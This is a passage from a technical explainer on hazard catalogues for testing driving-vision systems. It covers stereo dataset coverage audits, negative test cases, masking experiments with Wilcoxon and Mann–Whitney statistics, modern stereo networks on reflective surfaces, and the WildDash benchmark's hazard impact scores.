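Coverage was weakest for the camera. Its two locations had 34 entries but only nine accepted examples, none of them for the electronics. This is probably because people who publish a dataset use clean, working cameras and throw away bad recordings. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but cameras in cars get dirty and age. Coverage of the medium was also poor, and the only accepted example of fog or haze came from the animated film.

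Of the 47 hazards with an accepted example, 26 appeared in only one of the five datasets, and none appeared in all five. Someone testing a stereo algorithm on KITTI alone would have missed most of the hazards in the other four.

The two audits also show that coverage depends strongly on the wording of the checklist. KITTI covered about 26 percent of the relevant entries in 2015 but only 12 percent in 2017, although the second audit included additional KITTI images. The wording of ID 1120 is one reason for such changes. In the generic catalogue, it means a longer exposure than expected, and the first audit found an example. The stereo checklist requires one of the two images to be largely overexposed while the other still shows plenty of detail, and the second audit found no such pair. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only if the audits use the same checklist and the same rules for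 accepting examples.

### Border cases and negative test cases

A hazard without an example in the dataset calls for a new test image, but the correct result for that image isn't always a good depth map. Software testers distinguish three kinds of test case, and the 2017 paper applied the distinction to vision. A positive test case is a normal situation that should cause no trouble. A border case is barely within the specification, and the algorithm should still produce a meaningful result. A negative test case is outside the specification, and the algorithm should fail in a defined way, for example by marking the affected pixels as invalid.

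The team published 32 of the missing tests as suggestions for new datasets, 16 of them border cases and 16 negative. Some examples are:

| Hazard ID | Missing test | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Several evenly spaced lights in one row of the image | Border |
| 754 | A prominent rainbow effect in mist | Border |
| 926 | Similar amounts of dirt on both lenses, but in different places | Border |
| 719 | A camera between two parallel mirrors that face each other | Negative |
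| 916 | Dust or dried mud on one lens, which blurs part of the image | Negative |
| 921 | A clean crack through the centre of a lens | Negative |
| 1261 | One of the two cameras delivers a negative image | Negative |

With two facing mirrors, the cameras see a seemingly endless row of reflections. Any match the algorithm finds among them may give a plausible distance to something that is not there, so the safe output for those pixels is "invalid". With the cracked lens, the image is clear and sharp apart from the crack, and an algorithm could go on producing depth maps as if the lens were intact.

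Whether a case is border or negative depends on the system. The team assumed a very broad domain and required a lot of robustness, but some of its choices are still debatable. It classed dirt on both lenses as a border case and dried mud on one lens as negative. The makers of a delivery robot that has to work on muddy tracks might class both as border cases, because the robot cannot stop every time its camera gets dirty.

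Ordinary scoring does not reward algorithms for reporting failure. In the 2015 experiment, a pixel that the algorithm marked as invalid counted as an error, just like a wrong distance, so guessing could improve its score but never lower it. Zendel argues that this is dangerous in safety-critical systems, because they may output a made-up result for a scene they cannot interpret, and that negative test cases correct this by rewarding a report of failure.

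One image for each of the 32 cases would still be a weak test. It might show that an algorithm failed with a certain amount of mud on the lens, but not how much mud it could tolerate. The team therefore recommended series of images in which a hazard gradually increases until the algorithm fails.

### Conditions in combination

Hazard coverage treats each catalogue entry separately. A dataset with a foggy afternoon and a clear night therefore covers both fog and darkness, even though it has no foggy night to test a system on.

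A different measure, k-projection coverage, deals with such combinations. Engineers label each image with its conditions, such as weather, time of day and road surface, and then check which combinations of k conditions occur. For a domain with ten properties of four possible values each, there are 4^10, or more than a million, complete combinations. With k = 2, only pairs of values matter. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten properties and 16 pairs of values for each, so the number to cover is

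45 × 16 = 720

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, use this measure as one step in building a test dataset. Their process adds images with missing combinations until coverage reaches a target. It then checks whether the system performs worse on the new images than on the old ones, since a good test image should expose a weakness. They tried the process on a system that recognises stop signs and one that finds railway tracks. In both cases, measured performance fell after they enlarged the dataset. This drop is limited evidence that the process works, because engineers are allowed to filter out new images that do not lower performance.

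The measure can also suggest combinations that almost never occur. Sahu and Carlan mention sunshine with snow and a rainbow, and they recommend filtering the suggestions by how likely each combination is and how hard it would be to record. An expert has already made that kind of judgement for the entries in a task checklist. But k-projection coverage needs only a label for each condition, and software can label far more images than a team of experts could examine.

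### Automatic tagging

The first audit covered 243 image pairs, but a modern driving dataset can have millions of images. In recent studies, researchers have therefore tried to tag conditions with vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. Zendel's group has also trained prototype classifiers for individual hazards.

For an audit, accuracy alone is as misleading a measure of such a tagger as it is of segmentation. If fog is rare, a model that answers "clear" every time is nearly always right but finds none of the fog. The F1 score reveals this failure. It combines precision P, the share of images tagged as foggy that really are, with recall R, the share of foggy images that the model tags as such:

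F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The model that always answers "clear" has an F1 score of 0 for fog.

*Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* (2025) compares several models on traffic images. GPT4-Vision had the highest mean accuracy across all categories, 75 percent, while CogAgent had the highest mean F1 score, only 0.53. For weather, Composer-HD had an accuracy of 76.7 percent but an F1 score of 0.375, a gap that suggests it did much worse on some kinds of weather than on others. Weather is difficult to classify partly because several terms can fit the same image, and a single image may not contain enough clues to choose between them. Road condition was easier, and CogVLM reached 99.2 percent accuracy with an F1 score of 0.866.

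Newer models still have trouble with some of the conditions that matter most, such as light fog at night. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (October 2026) reports a test on Seeing Through Fog, a dataset from northern Europe in which every image has a weather label. The answer "fog" counted as correct for both light and dense fog. For light fog at night, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct was correct 9 percent of the time, Cosmos-Reason2-8B 4 percent and Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct 5 percent.

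The study also notes that the models' answers may not match the way the dataset's makers applied labels, which could explain some of the errors. An image labelled as light fog may look merely dark to anyone else. All three models are also fairly small, and larger ones might do better. Still, an audit based on these tags would find at most nine of every 100 images of light fog at night, and a team might then go out to record scenes it already has.

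Developers already use such tags. *M⁴World* (2026), a system that generates driving video, uses Qwen3-VL to label the weather and time of day of its training clips. Qwen3-VL receives only the first image of each clip, so it cannot detect rain that starts a few seconds later.

Other projects are extending the range of tags. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) examines whether vision-language models can recognise the elements of an operational design domain without special training. Its dataset, ODD-TAX-232, has 232 concepts, including 12 weather conditions and 42 trigger conditions. An earlier system, ContextVLM, distinguished only 24 contexts.

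*Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) introduces 503,875 images for training smaller, faster detectors. Three people labelled each image for 12 weather attributes, including spray from the road and water or snow on the windscreen, which resemble the camera hazards that the stereo datasets lacked. But the classes for these three attributes are strongly imbalanced. The images also come from only 227 videos, an average of about 2,200 per video, so many probably show nearly the same scene.

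Even a perfect weather tagger could check only a small part of the stereo checklist. Confirming ID 6 requires finding a lamp and its reflection in the same row of the image, and confirming ID 1094, in which one of the two cameras is out of focus, requires comparing the left and right images. False tags are a particular problem for hazard coverage because a single one is enough to make a missing hazard count as covered. A person can guard against this with little effort by checking one proposed image for each entry, which means at most 117 images per dataset for the stereo checklist.

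## Whether catalogued hazards degrade stereo vision

Hazard coverage is a useful measure only if the hazards make vision algorithms perform worse. Zendel and colleagues tested this in 2015 with the images from their first audit. Their evaluators had drawn 236 outlines around hazards in the three stereo datasets, so the team could compare an algorithm's error rates inside and outside these outlines.

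### The masking experiment

The team scored each algorithm on four sets of pixels, which they called masks:

- **Shape** contains the pixels inside the outline, for example those of a blank wall.
- **Box** is a rectangle around the outline.
- **Rand** is a box of the same size at a random position in the same image. A later journal version of the study used 100 random boxes for each outline.
- **All** is the whole image except a strip along the left edge, where the left camera sees points that are outside the right camera's view.

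The random boxes are a control. Scores from small areas vary more than scores from whole images, and images with a marked hazard might be harder throughout. If either explained a high error rate inside the outlines, the random boxes should have a high error rate too.

A pixel counted as wrong if its disparity was off by more than two pixels or if the algorithm gave no value. The error for a mask is

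error = wrong pixels in the mask / pixels in the mask that have ground truth

Two pixels is a generous limit. With the example cameras described earlier, a disparity two pixels too small makes an object 50 metres away appear to be 70 metres away. The team wanted to know whether an algorithm had found roughly the right match rather than how precise its measurement was.

None of the six algorithms was a neural network. SAD compares the brightness of small windows in the two images, and CEN compares which pixels in a window are lighter or darker than the central one. SGBM also penalises sudden jumps in disparity. The other three were newer and slower. CVF smooths the matching scores without blurring edges, PM fits small slanted planes to the scene, and SCAA combines matches at several image scales.

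The table shows the error inside the outlines (shape) divided by the error over whole images (all).

| Algorithm | KITTI | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 1.17 | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| CEN | 1.68 | 1.83 | 1.58 |
| SGBM | 1.84 | 1.95 | 1.67 |
| CVF | 1.29 | 1.60 | 1.76 |
| PM | 2.23 | 1.49 | 1.65 |
| SCAA | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.97 |

In the SGBM row, the algorithm's error rate in hazard areas was 1.84 times its overall rate on KITTI, 1.95 times on Middlebury 2006 and 1.67 times on Middlebury 2014. For example, if it got 10 percent of all pixels wrong on Middlebury 2006, it would have got about 19.5 percent wrong in hazard areas. All 18 ratios are above 1, and the median is about 1.6. The journal version has slightly different values, from 1.07 to 2.31.

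Boxes gave results close to those from outlines, and random boxes gave results close to those from whole images. The team concluded that evaluators can often draw a quick box instead of a careful outline.

### Testing for chance

Many of the outlines are small, so some of the extra errors could be due to chance. The journal version, which Zendel reprints, therefore adds a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test compares two masks image by image:

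1. For each image pair, subtract the error in one mask from the error in the other.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs. The smallest gets rank 1, and ties share the average of their ranks.
3. Give each rank the sign of its difference and add up the results.

If x and y are the errors in the two masks, R is the rank and N is the number of differences that are not zero, then

W = Σ sign(x − y) × R

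σ = √(N(N + 1)(2N + 1) / 6)

z = W / σ

If the two masks are equally hard, the positive and negative ranks roughly cancel and z is close to 0. In that case, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5 percent of the time, the usual limit for calling a difference significant.

Suppose the outlined area is harder in eight of ten image pairs, and the two exceptions have the smallest differences. The ranks 1 to 10 sum to 55, and making ranks 1 and 2 negative reduces the sum to 49. With σ = √385, or about 19.6, z is 2.5, so the difference is significant. Because the test uses ranks, a single image with an extreme error cannot determine the result.

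In the next table, a positive value means that the first mask named was harder. The last row pools the results of all six algorithms.

| Algorithm | Shape against all | Box against all | Shape against rand | Box against rand | Shape against box | Rand against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 4.79 | 4.00 | 4.40 | 3.55 | 4.54 | 0.46 |
| CEN | 5.95 | 5.72 | 4.98 | 4.70 | 3.22 | 0.08 |
| SGBM | 4.89 | 4.92 | 4.16 | 4.15 | 2.74 | −0.33 |
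| CVF | 2.19 | 2.50 | 2.36 | 2.48 | 0.36 | −1.17 |
| PM | 4.03 | 4.01 | 3.21 | 3.37 | 0.20 | −0.81 |
| SCAA | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 1.40 | 0.58 | −1.18 |
| Pooled | 9.64 | 9.43 | 8.53 | 8.23 | 4.89 | −1.10 |

For five of the six algorithms, the hazard areas were significantly harder than both random boxes and whole images. Random boxes did not differ significantly from whole images for any algorithm, so the small size of the hazard areas does not explain the result.

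SCAA never reached significance, although it had the highest ratio of all on Middlebury 2014. This is probably because most of the image pairs compared are from KITTI, where SCAA did almost as well inside the hazard outlines as elsewhere. Only pairs with a marked hazard can be compared, which leaves at most 98, and 62 of those are from KITTI.

The pooled z values are probably too high. Each image pair is counted six times, once per algorithm, but the six results are not independent because algorithms tend to fail in the same places. In the worst case, where all six results are identical for every image pair, z would be too high by a factor of √6, about 2.4. Dividing by this factor leaves 3.9 for shape against all, but only 2.0 for shape against box, which is barely significant.

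The difference between shape and box is also doubtful because part of it may come from the scoring rule. It was significant only for SAD, CEN and SGBM, which discard matches in areas with little texture, and the discarded pixels count as wrong. The other three algorithms finish with a smoothing filter instead. An outline around a blank wall contains only the wall, whereas a box also includes some of the textured surroundings, where fewer matches are discarded.

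### Why KITTI is weak evidence

Only about 37 percent of the KITTI pixels inside the outlines had ground truth, because the hazards also disturb the laser scanner. Glass lets much of the scanner's light through, mirrors deflect it, and very dark surfaces reflect little of it.

The remaining pixels are therefore not a fair sample of the hazard. On a car with large windows, for example, the scanner may measure the paintwork but not the glass, so the algorithm's score covers only the paintwork. This could hide the worst errors. The missing measurements also leave few pixels per outline, which makes the results erratic, and both the highest and lowest ratios in the first table are from KITTI.

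Middlebury's ground truth comes from patterns of light projected onto the scene, and it covers more than 90 percent of the pixels inside the outlines. The Middlebury results are therefore more reliable, but they come from only 36 image pairs with marked hazards, all taken indoors under controlled conditions. The evidence is weakest for road scenes, where a wrong distance estimate could cause a crash.

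### Difficult images in five dataset groups

The 2017 audit, with its stricter checklist of 117 hazards, gave the team another chance to test the link. This time they scored whole images. They ran eight algorithms, including MC-CNN, which uses a neural network to compare small patches of the two images. For each algorithm, they sorted the images into five bins according to the share of pixels that were off by more than four pixels:

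| Bin | Share of wrong pixels |
|---|---|
| A | Under 5% |
| B | 5–10% |
| C | 10–20% |
| D | 20–50% |
| E | 50% or more |

They then compared the images chosen as hazard examples with the whole dataset. In all five dataset groups and for every algorithm, hazard images were more common in the difficult bins D and E and less common in the easy bins A and B.

This extends the 2015 result to more datasets and a learned method, but the audit's selection rules probably strengthened the effect, because they favoured images with large or strong hazards. The team reported no significance test for this comparison.

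Zendel and colleagues also investigated how many images are needed to compare algorithms. Sintel has 1,064 images with ground truth, and the audit had picked 13 of them as hazard examples. They calculated average scores for these 13, for 13 random images and for the 13 easiest. The hazard images separated the algorithms about as well as the random ones, but scores on the easiest images differed very little between algorithms.

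This gives no reason to prefer hazard images for ranking algorithms, since random images did as well and require no experts. But when an algorithm fails on a hazard image, engineers have a suspected cause. If the image was chosen for its glare spot, for example, they know to investigate the glare first.

An easier alternative would be to run several algorithms and keep the images on which they do worst. The team warns that this makes the selection depend on one way of scoring and may collect many examples of the same problem. It would also miss any hazard absent from the dataset, whereas a checklist can reveal such gaps.

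### Hard areas outside the outlines

The experiments show that areas marked with the help of the catalogue are harder than average, but not that the catalogue contains every kind of hard area. To test that, the team would have had to find the places where several algorithms failed and check whether each one matched an entry.

The existing outlines could not serve this purpose because evaluators only had to mark each hazard once per dataset. A second blank wall could remain unmarked and count as part of the control area, which makes the controls harder and probably causes the ratios to understate the effect. However, evaluators may have marked the most obvious example of each hazard, which would exaggerate the effect.

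The team also had no comparison group of analysts working without the list. Stereo researchers already knew that the most common hazards in the first audit, such as overexposure and missing texture, were difficult. A specialist without the list would probably have outlined many of the same areas. The experiment therefore supports the entries that the evaluators found but does not show that guidewords were needed to find them.

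The published ratios don't show which catalogued hazards matter most, because they combine all the hazards in a dataset. A few severe hazards could account for most of the extra errors while others had no effect.

### Stereo networks in 2025 and 2026

Neural networks have since replaced the algorithms of 2015, and several groups have tested them on surfaces that the catalogue lists as hazards. *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth* (Zama Ramirez, Tosi and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that is the closest modern counterpart to the masking experiment. The competition used Booster, a dataset of indoor scenes with many transparent and reflective objects, and scored these surfaces separately from the rest of the image. The test set had 169 image pairs.

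The table shows the percentage of pixels that were off by more than two pixels. CREStereo was the organisers' baseline, and the other four were competition entries. The last column is calculated from the published percentages and corresponds to the ratio of shape to all in 2015.

| Method | Transparent or mirror surfaces | Whole image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRC-B | 42.5% | 25.5% | 1.67 |
| Robot01-vRobotit | 45.2% | 30.0% | 1.51 |
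| NJUST-KMG | 50.3% | 22.6% | 2.22 |
| weouibaguette | 52.3% | 19.3% | 2.71 |
| CREStereo | 59.6% | 35.8% | 1.67 |

The ratios are in about the same range as those of 2015, or higher. The comparison is rough because the competition covered only one family of hazards. Its images were also 4,112 pixels wide, more than three times the width of KITTI's, so a two-pixel error is smaller relative to the image.

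Of the four competition entries, the one from weouibaguette had the lowest error over whole images but the highest on transparent and mirror surfaces. Its disparities on those surfaces were off by 18.5 pixels on average, compared with 1.3 pixels on other materials.

Zama Ramirez and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training data. Laser scanners and similar instruments fail on glass and mirrors, so correct distances for these surfaces are rare in that data. The gap that weakened the KITTI results in 2015 therefore also affects training. The correct distance can also be ambiguous, because a camera looking through a glass door receives light from both the door and the room behind it. A robot that has to get through the doorway needs the distance to the door.

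One remedy is to combine stereo matching with a network that estimates depth from a single image. Such a network relies on shape and context, so it can recognise a window pane even where the two images offer no reliable match. FoundationStereo, a large stereo network, and *PromptStereo* (2026) both use single-image depth. *PromptStereo* beat the next-best method in its comparison, MGStereo, by over 50 percent on Booster, but only when trained on a broad mix of data, not when trained on Scene Flow, a computer-generated dataset. *WAVE-Stereo* (2026) also reports strong results on Booster, but without a separate single-image network.

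The same hazards still cause failures in the newest systems. *Lite Any Stereo V2* (2026) reports that it and other leading methods can fail in scenes with strong reflections, transparent surfaces or severe changes in illumination. The errors in *MLG-Stereo*'s (2026) five worst results on Middlebury cluster around partly hidden structures, such as thin railings, and along edges next to weak texture.

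Surfaces that are both blank and shiny are especially difficult. *Disparity Estimation of Planar Reflective Surfaces Using Specular Reflections* (2026) tests three pretrained networks on flat, textureless objects that visibly reflect a lamp. The networks typically fail. According to the paper, further training on such objects is practically useless because the networks depend on texture to find matches. The paper proposes estimating the surface's disparity from the lamp's reflection, a form of glare, which the catalogue lists as a hazard.

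A method from November 2026 reduces some of these errors by making the results for the left and right images consistent. *Left-Right-Consistent Iterative Stereo Matching via Cross-Injection* (2026) shows examples in which the method corrects FoundationStereo on glass, reflections, lens flare and blank areas. On transparent objects it usually gives the depth of the nearest surface, although its training data did not enforce this. The examples were selected because the improvement was visible. The method also loses some fine detail, and on KITTI it sometimes worsens FoundationStereo's tendency to smear street lamps that stand against the sky.

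Errors of this kind can stop a robot. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) tests a robot with an active stereo camera, which projects infrared light to add texture to the scene. With a standard way of merging depth images into a map, the robot stopped about eight times every ten metres on glossy tiles lit through a window. When the researchers used estimates of the depth measurements' reliability to build the map, the robot's success rate rose from 15.5 to 85.5 percent on the tiles, from 35 to 94.5 percent in a corridor with a polished floor and from 42.5 to 88 percent near glass walls.

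## WildDash: a driving dataset built from the catalogue

After its two stereo audits of other groups' datasets, the Vienna group next built its own, WildDash, and chose the images for the hazards they contained. WildDash contains dashcam images for semantic segmentation and has a website that scores algorithms on them. It opened in January 2018, and Zendel, Honauer and colleagues described it later that year in the paper *WildDash*.

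The team took most of its class definitions from Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of street scenes from Central European cities, so that people could test their existing algorithms on WildDash. It had to extend some definitions to cover the rest of the world, so a motorised three-wheeled taxi, for example, counts as a motorcycle and a pedal rickshaw counts as a bicycle.

### Ten risk clusters

The team made a task checklist for road scenes much as it had for stereo vision, again leaving out most entries about time because the algorithm processes only one image. The team then merged the entries into ten groups, which it called risk clusters.

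| Cluster | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Blur | Motion blur, poor focus, compression artefacts |
| Coverage | Snow, leaves or unusual markings on the road |
| Distortion | Lens distortion, for example from a wide-angle lens |
| Bonnet ("hood") | Parts of the camera's own car in the image |
| Occlusion | Objects partly hidden or cut off by the image border |
| Overexposure | Overexposed areas, glare, halos |
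| Particles | Fog, mist, rain or snow in the air |
| Underexposure | Dark areas, twilight, night |
| Variations | Unusual examples of a class, such as rare vehicles |
| Windscreen | Smudges, raindrops, wipers, reflections of the car's interior |

One reason for merging was the number of images needed. An audit needs only one example of each hazard, but measuring how much a hazard lowers an algorithm's score takes many. The stereo checklist has 117 entries, so a dataset with 20 images for each would need 2,340 images, about 11 times the number of road scenes in the first version of WildDash.

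The other reason was that the cause of a defect is often impossible to tell from the image. A street may look blurred because the camera was moving or because it was badly focused.

The catalogue lists hazards by where they arise, whereas the clusters group them by how they look. This makes images easier to label, but it loses information that an engineer would need to fix a problem. For example, a low score on blurred images doesn't show whether the remedy is a shorter exposure, a refocused lens or less video compression. Merging also averages over hazards of very different strength. Slight snowfall and dense fog both belong to the particles cluster, and Zendel and colleagues noticed that performance varied a lot within it. They planned to split the cluster, but the second version of WildDash still has a single particles cluster.

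Some catalogued hazards, such as a person reflected in a shop window (ID 706), have no obvious cluster. The labels also refer to clusters instead of hazard IDs, so they are not enough to calculate hazard coverage comparable with the figures for the stereo datasets.

### Choosing and labelling the images

The images come from YouTube videos whose makers had released them under an open licence or given permission. Each video had to come from a forward-facing dashcam and show at least one hazard. It also had to include some images from before and after the hazard so that the team could later extend the dataset to tasks involving motion.

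From these videos the team picked about 1,800 images, aiming for a mixture of countries, seasons and types of road. It then gave each image a severity for each of the ten clusters:

- **High** if the hazard clearly affects large parts of the image or changes the appearance of people or vehicles.
- **Low** if the hazard is present but does neither.
- **None** if it is absent.

The first version contained 226 of these images. The team published 70 with their ground truth and kept the ground truth of the other 156 secret, so that nobody could tune an algorithm to the correct answers. Those 156 consisted of 141 ordinary road scenes with various hazards and 15 negative test cases, for which an algorithm should ideally report failure.

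### Scoring negative tests

The 15 negative tests range from altered street scenes, such as an upside-down one, to pure sensor noise, a close-up of a white wall and an aquarium. Most benchmarks could not score such images. Cityscapes, for example, ignores every pixel that has no valid class in the ground truth, so an algorithm could label an aquarium as a busy road without lowering its score.

The team stores a best-case answer for each negative test that has one, so that an algorithm is not penalised for recognising real content, such as the road in an upside-down street. A pixel counts as correct if the algorithm either gives it the best-case class or marks it as void, meaning invalid. In the upside-down street, a pixel of sky may be labelled "sky" or void, but not "road". In an image of pure noise, only void is correct.

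On ordinary images, by contrast, void counts as an error wherever the ground truth has a class. An algorithm therefore has to detect which inputs it cannot classify reliably. A quick method suggested on the WildDash website is to mark a pixel as void whenever the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. The threshold must be the same for all images, and special treatment for the known negative tests counts as cheating.

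The website weights the two kinds of test by how many there are of each, so negative tests make up 18.6 percent of the overall score in the current version. An algorithm that marked every pixel of every image as void would get full marks on the negative tests and nothing on the rest, and would score 18.6 percent overall.

### How much each hazard lowered the score

To measure the effect of a hazard, the team divided the images by severity and calculated the mIoU for each group. It then combined the three scores into one value, the impact:

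impact = 1 − min(low, high) / max(none, low)

Here "none", "low" and "high" are the mIoU scores for images with that severity of the hazard. An impact of 0 means no effect, and 0.5 means that the hazard halves the score. The formula in the 2018 paper has "none" and "high" swapped, which would give an impact of 0 for overexposure. The version above reproduces the paper's results apart from one rounding difference. The WildDash website uses the same version with the sign reversed.

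For overexposure, the scores were 32.2 percent for images without it, 23.5 for low severity and 17.0 for high. The smaller of "low" and "high" is 17.0, and the larger of "none" and "low" is 32.2. The impact is therefore

1 − 17.0 / 32.2 = 0.47

The table gives the 2018 results for a network trained on Mapillary Vistas, a dataset of street scenes from around the world. The last column is a simpler measure, the relative change from "none" to "high", calculated here from the published scores.

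| Cluster | None | Low | High | Impact | Change from none to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 | −47% |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 | −34% |
| Bonnet | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 | −32% |
| Coverage | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 0.17 | −8% |
| Distortion | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 0.15 | −15% |
| Windscreen | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 0.12 | −13% |
| Variations | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 0.09 | −4% |
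| Blur | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 | +6% |
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 | +15% |
| Particles | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 | −3% |

The network did better on images with severe occlusion than on images with none (30.4 against 26.4), but the formula still gives occlusion a positive impact. The same is true of blur. The formula can never give a negative impact, because "low" appears in both parts of the fraction, so the smaller of "low" and "high" can never exceed the larger of "none" and "low".

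This also means chance alone produces a positive impact. Suppose a hazard has no effect and the three scores are random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The larger of two such scores averages 0.56σ above the mean and the smaller 0.56σ below it, so the expected gap is about 1.13σ. With a mean of 30 and a σ of 2 points, the expected impact would be about 0.07. The four lowest impacts in the table are therefore weak evidence of any effect.

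The occlusion result may have been the reverse of what was expected because of how the team scored it. For this cluster, they counted only people and vehicles and ignored the class with the largest area, which is usually the fully visible object in front. Images without occlusion probably contain fewer road users, so a mistake about one of them affects the score more.

The larger values are more convincing, but they may not be due to the hazard alone, because the groups contain different scenes. The network scored 19.6 percent in tunnels and 31.3 percent in cities. Tunnels are dark, so they add to the apparent effect of underexposure, but their uniform walls and rarity in the training data may also lower the score. A bonnet covers only the bottom of the image, but images that show one may also differ in how the owner mounted the camera. The website describes an impact of 10 percent for blur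 as the expected loss compared with a similar image without blur, which is justified only if the images being compared are similar.

### From Cityscapes to WildDash

The 2018 paper's best-known result compares three networks of the same design on WildDash as a whole. Zendel and colleagues trained one on Cityscapes, one on a similar number of Mapillary images, and one on all 20,000 Mapillary images with public ground truth. The table shows their mIoU in percent, and the WildDash scores come from the hidden images.

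| Training data | Cityscapes | Mapillary | WildDash | WildDash negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 63.8 | 30.3 | 15.4 | 7.2 |
| Mapillary, small subset | 44.8 | 50.2 | 27.4 | 12.9 |
| Mapillary, all | 46.3 | 52.3 | 29.8 | 27.4 |

The network trained on Cityscapes lost about three quarters of its score when tested on WildDash. Its Cityscapes score was inflated because the test images come from only three recordings in Central European cities and look much like the training images. The network also lost 33 points on Mapillary, where most images show clear weather in daylight, so the catalogued hazards cannot be the only cause of the drop on WildDash.

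Training on the small Mapillary subset gave a much better result on WildDash than training on about as many Cityscapes images, which suggests that variety mattered more than quantity. Adding the remaining Mapillary images raised the WildDash score by only 2.4 points. It also more than doubled the score on negative tests, though that could partly be luck because there were only 15 negative test images.

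In a negative test with an upside-down street, the network with the most training data wavered between "road" and "sky" in the upper part of the image, apparently because it had learned that the sky is at the top. Its confidence was clearly lower on altered and unrelated images than on normal ones, so a confidence threshold like the one the website suggests could have caught some of these errors.

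### WildDash 2

The small number of images limited what the first version could show about individual hazards. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, 2022) presented WildDash 2, which is more than 20 times as large. Of its 5,032 images, 4,256 are public and 776 are for the benchmark, including 144 negative tests. The team drew on dashcam videos from over 150 countries. More than 2,000 of the images come from regions that earlier datasets had mostly neglected, such as Africa, the Middle East and Oceania.

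The new version also has a harder task, panoptic segmentation. The algorithm must give each pixel a class and separate individual people and vehicles. For example, it must outline each car in a row of parked cars, which semantic segmentation can label as a single area of "car".

The usual score is panoptic quality, or PQ. A predicted segment counts as a match (TP) if it has the same class as a true segment and their IoU is above 0.5. Unmatched predictions are false positives (FP), and unmatched true segments are false negatives (FN). Then

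PQ = (sum of the IoU of all matches) / (TP + FP/2 + FN/2)

Suppose a street has four cars. An algorithm outlines three of them with IoUs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, misses the fourth and reports one that does not exist. The IoUs add up to 2.4 and the denominator is 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4, so PQ is 0.6.

A model gets no credit for outlining an object perfectly if it assigns the wrong class. Pickups and vans caused many such errors, because older datasets put some of them under "car" and others under "truck". The team gave both vehicles their own class and relabelled three existing datasets to match. It also added a more lenient score for broad categories, which counts a van labelled as a car as a correctly identified vehicle because that is accurate enough for most driving decisions.

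In negative tests, as before, an object counts as correct if it matches the best-case answer. The scoring program also replaces any area the algorithm marks as invalid with the best-case answer, so reporting failure raises the score.

### Which impacts were significant

With more images, the team could test whether the differences between severity groups were due to chance. It used the Mann–Whitney U test, which suits groups of different sizes. The test compares every image in one group with every image in the other and counts how often the first group's image has the higher score. If the hazard makes no difference, each group should score higher in about half the pairs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the hazard had no effect. The team called p-values below 0.05 significant.

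Severe particles, for instance, appear in only 1.9 percent of all images. If the hidden road scenes have the same share, about 12 of the 632 contain severe particles and about 592 have none. For the difference to be significant, the clear image would need to have the better result in about two thirds of the roughly 7,100 possible pairs. A small group can therefore show a significant difference only if the effect is large.

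The team tested two networks, one trained on Mapillary alone and the other made by training the first further on an equal mixture of Mapillary and WildDash 2. The impacts are percentages of PQ, with p-values in brackets.

| Cluster | Images with high severity | Impact, Mapillary only | Impact, with WildDash 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10.6% | 46.6% (0.0002) | 21.0% (0.0008) |
| Particles | 1.9% | 30.0% (0.0007) | 14.8% (0.0595) |
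| Windscreen | 4.1% | 28.7% (0.0015) | 26.3% (0.0028) |
| Underexposure | 6.7% | 28.4% (0.0003) | 11.0% (0.0057) |
| Blur | 6.0% | 22.6% (0.0028) | 15.5% (0.0588) |
| Overexposure | 8.2% | 15.7% (0.0060) | 6.7% (0.0595) |
| Variations | 0.5% | 12.3% (0.1502) | 6.1% (0.1115) |
| Bonnet | 18.9% | 8.8% (0.0694) | 6.3% (0.0191) |
| Occlusion | 41.0% | 3.3% (0.0202) | 2.6% (0.1165) |
| Distortion | 0.1% | 0.0% (0.0967) | 0.0% (0.0914) |

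For the network trained on Mapillary alone, seven of the ten impacts were significant. The paper's discussion lists the bonnet as significant, but its p-value of 0.0694 is above the 0.05 limit. Running ten tests also makes it more likely that at least one result appears significant by chance. A common correction divides the limit by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005 and would leave five significant clusters: coverage, particles, windscreen, underexposure and blur.

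The order is very different from that of 2018. Particles rose from the lowest impact to the second highest, while overexposure fell from first to sixth. The two studies used different networks and scores, but the small number of images in 2018 probably also contributed to the change. The 2018 figures should therefore not be used as a general ranking of hazards.

Rare hazards are still a problem. The team found hardly any public videos with strong lens distortion and decided against adding it artificially, so only about five images in the dataset have it. With so few images, an impact of 0.0 percent does not show that distortion is harmless. Images with severe particles are also scarce, partly because rain is often invisible in a still image or shows up only as drops on the windscreen, which belong to another cluster.

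Further training with WildDash 2 raised PQ from 37.6 to 42.2 percent on the hidden images and from 17.1 to 21.1 percent on the negative tests. PQ on Mapillary fell by one point. The impact of every hazard shrank except that of distortion, which was already zero, and the impact of the windscreen shrank least. Zendel and colleagues conclude that the network became more robust. Some of the gain may simply reflect that the network had now seen thousands of images that the same team had selected and labelled.

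The scores do not support the paper's statement that WildDash 2 is harder than Mapillary for the network trained only on Mapillary. That network had a PQ of 35.1 percent on Mapillary and 37.6 percent on WildDash 2. The two averages cover different classes, but the network also did better on WildDash 2 for both vans and pickups.

### Automatic hazard classifiers

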